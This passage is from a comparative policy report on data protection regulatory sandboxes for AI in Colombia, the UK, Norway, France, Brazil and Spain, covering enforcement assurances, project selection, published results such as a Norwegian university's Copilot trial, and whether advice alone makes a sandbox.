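The SIC's later study of data protection law and AI, which OlarteMoure reported, also had a separate origin, since the SIC wrote it under CONPES 4144, the national AI policy of 2025. Its recommendations are the kind of advice the SIC promised in 2021, but their subject alone does not show that the sandbox influenced them. To show that influence, the study would have to use something the SIC learned from the credit model, the chatbot or diyosoy, such as a point on which Law 1581 gave a developer no clear answer.

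## How it compares with other data protection sandboxes

The data protection authorities of the UK, Norway, France and Brazil have also opened sandboxes. The UK, Norway and France have published results, and Brazil began testing in March 2026. Camacho Gutiérrez compares Colombia with Norway, France and Brazil, but her account stops at about May 2024. For the UK, she examines an advice hub that four regulators shared. She leaves out the data protection authority's own sandbox because its topics did not explicitly include AI, though it has since admitted several AI projects.

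### The four schemes up to 2026

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) opened the oldest of the four sandboxes in 2019. It has helped more than 25 organisations, according to *Objective 2*, a chapter of the ICO's 2025/26 annual report. The AI projects listed in the ICO's *Current projects* include a system for preventing falls by elderly patients and a police tool that predicts serious harm after a domestic abuse incident. The log on the ICO's *Latest news* page shows a new entrant, a project on child-centred AI, in February 2026. The ICO publishes an exit report when a project ends, but the log lists none for the falls system or the police tool.

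Norway's authority, Datatilsynet, got the idea for its sandbox partly from a visit to England and talks with the ICO. Paul and Åm (2025), in *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation*, studied the sandbox's documents, interviewed three officials and counted 16 projects up to December 2024. Each project normally lasted three to six months. A project manager spent about half of their time on it, usually with two colleagues, such as a lawyer and a technologist. The state made the funding permanent in 2022, and the scheme widened from AI to digitalisation in general. Datatilsynet's *Reports from the sandbox projects* includes four reports from February 2026 from a joint sandbox with the financial supervisor on fraud, money laundering and digital identity.

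France's authority, the CNIL, picks a theme for each round. The first was health in 2021, followed by education in 2022, AI in public services in 2023 and products for older people in 2024. The AI call offered three places, but the CNIL's *Artificial intelligence and public services "sandbox"* (2023) announced four winners and help for four other projects. The CNIL's *Annual report* for 2025 counts six supported projects for older people.

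Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, has a firmer legal basis for its sandbox pilot than the SIC had. Complementary Law 182, a 2021 statute on start-ups and innovation, authorises the pilot, according to *Regulatory Sandbox* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database.

| | Colombia (SIC) | UK (ICO) | Norway (Datatilsynet) | France (CNIL) | Brazil (ANPD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Admissions in 2021 and 2022 | Since 2019 | Since 2020 | Since 2021 | Call in 2025, testing since March 2026 |
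| Legal concession | None | No exemption, but "some comfort" on enforcement in 2019 | No exemption, but no corrective measures intended during participation | None | 2023 proposal allowed lighter requirements if necessary |
| Who may enter | Companies and public bodies with e-commerce, advertising or marketing projects | Organisations of any size and sector | Organisations established in Norway that accept openness | Varies by theme; for AI, public bodies and private bodies serving them | Proposed for developers of machine learning and generative AI |
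| Stage of project | Design, before any processing | In development | From early design to ready for use | In development, or deployed but still open to change | Advanced enough to test |
| Number of projects | 3 | More than 25 organisations | 16 by December 2024, plus 4 joint projects reported in 2026 | 4 winners in 2023, 6 projects in 2025 | 3 selected |
| What is published | Rules and project announcements | Exit reports and a report on lessons across projects | Project plans, exit reports and a report on transparency | Summaries of the first three rounds | Selection scores, testing method and first monitoring report |

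### What participants may expect on enforcement

Norway, like Colombia, gave no exemption from data protection law. But its data protection authority, Datatilsynet, said it did not intend to take corrective measures while an organisation was taking part. Camacho Gutiérrez argues that this could have the same effect as an exemption. That is partly true, since a participant with an unlawful system could expect several months without an order to change it. However, the law still applied, and Datatilsynet had only stated an intention and kept its powers.

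In practice the leniency may last longer. One official told Paul and Åm that the authority was unlikely to return to a former participant for enforcement, given how few inspections it could carry out. In 2019 the ICO made a vaguer offer of "some comfort from enforcement action" in a notice that appears in WiredGov's *The ICO Regulatory Sandbox is now open for applications*.

An assurance about enforcement would have mattered little in Colombia, because participants could not yet process any personal data for their projects. It mattered more in Norway, where the hospital trust Helse Bergen entered the sandbox with a finished system for predicting which patients would soon return to hospital. An authority can do without such an assurance if it admits only designs, but if it wants to see working systems, it should decide beforehand what it will do if it finds a breach.

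France's CNIL avoids calling its sandbox "regulatory". In its call for AI projects, the CNIL (2023) explained that the sandbox could not lift legal constraints, even temporarily, because data protection law did not allow it. The SIC took the same legal position but called its scheme a "regulatory sandbox". The French rules are more flexible about timing, because a project already in use can enter if its developer can still change it. Unlike the SIC's rules, they also include a phase after the six months of advice in which the participant puts the CNIL's recommendations into practice.

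The UK may allow a derogation sandbox for data protection, which Colombia's Decree 1732 rules out. In a January 2026 letter, the ICO (2026) reported that it had secured funding to study a scheme with a "time-limited derogation" from specific requirements. UKTN's *ICO explores new data protection sandbox* (2026) reports that the ICO concluded in July that the scheme was feasible but would need a change in the law, and left the decision to the government. The ICO said its existing sandbox was of limited use for tests on live personal data that push the boundaries of data protection principles, and promised to make that sandbox faster, with clearer conclusions for participants.

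Expected demand for the new UK scheme is small. *UK data-law exemptions for AI could bring significant benefits, regulator says* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports an ICO estimate that about 36 organisations could use it through 2040, or roughly three a year. The existing advisory sandbox helped more than 25 in about five years. A forecast is not strictly comparable with a count, but these figures cast some doubt on the idea that companies join sandboxes mainly to escape rules.

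### Choosing projects that can teach something

The SIC's three projects covered credit, a city chatbot and identity checks, so a lesson from one would not necessarily have helped with the next. The CNIL groups projects with similar problems under themes, and Datatilsynet does this for some of its projects, as it did with generative AI in 2024. But a developer may have to wait years for a suitable theme. In its AI round, the CNIL also gave lower priority to subjects it had recently dealt with, such as education.

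Datatilsynet requires applicants to accept openness about its assessments, yet 25 projects applied for the first four places and 21 for the next four. The SIC might therefore have been able to require publication without losing its applicants. The comparison is imperfect because 13 of Norway's first 16 projects had some connection with the public sector, where trade secrets matter less. Datatilsynet is less open about how it selects projects, since an internal committee judges which ones have enough "public value".

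Brazil's pilot has a narrower subject than the other sandboxes. Article 20 of the country's data protection law lets people request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing, and ask for information about the criteria behind them. Camacho Gutiérrez explains that the article's wording does not settle how this transparency should work for generative AI. The pilot therefore addresses a specific legal question, whereas the SIC offered general advice on privacy. The ANPD was also the only authority in her comparison to propose qualitative and quantitative indicators of participants' performance before its sandbox began.

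The ANPD spent more than a year and a half preparing its sandbox before it opened the call. It put its plan, *Sandbox Regulatório de Inteligência Artificial e Proteção de Dados no Brasil* (2023), out for consultation in October 2023. A draft call then went to its board. In *Voto nº 28/2024/DIR-MW/CD* (2024), Wimmer, the director responsible for the file, supported approving the draft with changes. Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority published results of regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence* dates the call to 27 June 2025 and the final selection to 14 October.

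The ANPD's *Resultado final* gives every approved applicant's score. Metatext (17.24 points), Synapse (16.33) and IA Greenworld (14.10) won places. Prevvine came fourth with 14.00, missing a place by a tenth of a point. It has good reason to examine the scoring, and the published results let it do so.

Testing began on 18 March 2026, 29 months after the consultation opened. The SIC took only nine months to go from its draft to its first admissions. In its first monitoring report, the ANPD explained that the opening cycle covered only adjustments to the companies' infrastructure, which could not yet answer the question about article 20. The report also describes Prevvine's medical AI platform, so the fourth-placed company may have joined. The pilot has no substantive findings yet, but outsiders will be able to judge them against the ANPD's published testing method, the *Metodologia de Testagem*.

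### A published result: Copilot at a Norwegian university

The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) used Datatilsynet's sandbox to study Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for Office programs. According to Paul and Åm, the project examined what privacy rules required of NTNU and other public bodies that wanted to use Copilot responsibly and lawfully. The exit report appeared in November 2024.

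NTNU first mapped 15 typical administrative processes, then chose three uses that would also be relevant to other public bodies: gathering information for white papers, writing meeting notes and handling cases by email. Fifteen employees received the full version of Copilot, which could read any internal document or email they could open themselves.

The participants had to tidy their files carefully beforehand, but this didn't solve every problem. People who had emailed an employee had not consented to Copilot having access to their messages. If a student wrote to ask for special exam arrangements because of an illness, Copilot would receive health data. Deleting old documents also didn't prevent Copilot from creating new sensitive information, for example by assessing the feelings of people in a meeting.

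Datatilsynet recommended that an organisation specify the privacy consequences of using Copilot, map the data it holds and uses, and clearly limit the tasks it gives the tool. NTNU decided against full deployment. As a customer, the university could not redesign Microsoft's product, so the advice changed only how it planned to use Copilot. The recommendations are still useful to any public body considering a similar assistant. Barranquilla's chatbot carried the same risk that users would disclose health details without being asked.

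Another Norwegian report shows how legal analysis can affect a design more directly. The company Simplifai wanted public bodies to use its machine learning tool to sort and archive emails. Datatilsynet found that a legal basis for archiving with AI does not necessarily cover continually training the algorithm on those emails. Developers can learn from this to separate archiving from training, and to leave training off until it has its own legal basis.

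The reports can also identify gaps in the law, as the SIC had hoped its own sandbox would. Norway's welfare agency, NAV, wanted to predict which people on sick leave would need follow-up two months later. Datatilsynet concluded that NAV lacked a sufficient legal basis for the processing and recommended creating one. Paul and Åm found no sign that one had been created, which surprised the officials they interviewed because NAV is so influential. Paul and Åm also see a conflict of roles when an authority that enforces data protection law starts to treat it as an obstacle to innovation.

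Norway's publication record may have gaps too. Paul and Åm mention 2024 projects by the Directorate of Health and the legal advice company Juridisk ABC, but neither appears on Datatilsynet's English list of reports.

### Spain's sandbox for the EU AI Act

A 2023 royal decree created Spain's sandbox to try out the requirements of the EU AI Act, the European law on AI systems, before they took effect. Participants also had to follow data protection law, but the tests were not about that law. A medical tool could meet the AI Act's requirements for documentation and human oversight and still lack a legal basis under data protection law for using patients' records.

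Spain's AI sandbox closed on 12 June 2026. *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026), the closing statement from the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, reports 44 applications and 11 systems that completed the programme. Participants received training and advice, analysed and adapted their systems, and then had their compliance checked. The compliance check is the clearest difference from the SIC's scheme, which had no test at the end.

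Spain published technical guides to the requirements for high-risk systems, which companies can use until the official standards are ready. The programme cost about 4.3 million euros, or roughly 390,000 euros for each system that finished. That figure overstates the cost of helping one company, because the money also paid for the guides, but it gives an idea of the budget a sandbox needs to do more than give advice.

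### Whether advice alone makes a sandbox

Camacho Gutiérrez asks what an advisory sandbox adds to the guidance that authorities already give. If participants get no relief from the law, she sees little reason to build a special legal structure around the advice. She also asks how much experimentation a scheme needs to count as a sandbox. Authorities differ on the term too. The shared UK advice hub avoided the word "sandbox", although government policy had presented the hub as a sandbox pilot.

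In its 2021 rules, the SIC wrote that there was no single concept of a sandbox and that schemes varied in their aims and legal powers. This is correct and supports calling the Colombian scheme a sandbox, but it does not show what the scheme's advice adds.

Datatilsynet's officials have a better definition of a sandbox, which requires lessons that other organisations can use but does not require exemptions. One official told Paul and Åm that a question relevant to only one company belonged in "normal guidance", while a sandbox meant "helping many by helping one". The SIC had the same aim, but without published lessons its sandbox helped three developers at most.

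The Norwegian reports support this answer fairly well. The Copilot trial tied the tool's problem with emails to particular tasks and showed that tidying files was not enough, although a good lawyer might have foreseen the problem itself. The Simplifai report turned a general rule about legal bases into a distinction a software team can apply. Datatilsynet also drew on its experience for a separate report on how to explain AI to users.

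The French and British outputs support the same conclusion. The CNIL's *Artificial intelligence and public services* (2025) announced the results of its AI round, which dealt with training databases, human intervention in decisions, data minimisation in generative AI and a new type of video. The ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Insights Report* (July 2024) collects lessons from several projects. The ICO has also published an exit report on a project in one of the SIC's chosen fields, Meta's system for measuring the effectiveness of advertisements with less tracking of individuals.

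It is much harder to show that other organisations have used these lessons. Camacho Gutiérrez found no indicators of success in the European schemes she studied, and no impact study from the CNIL. The ICO values the cost savings and growth opportunities from its support at up to £233 million over five years, but this figure covers its support for organisations generally, not the sandbox alone.

Running a sandbox also takes staff away from enforcement. Datatilsynet's sandbox budget rose from 3 million kroner in 2020 to 9.2 million in 2022, but an official still described choosing between sandbox projects and enforcement cases as very hard. In 2023 the authority had 68 staff and more than 4,200 new cases. An authority with that workload should answer familiar questions in ordinary guidance and keep the sandbox for questions it can settle only by studying a real project.
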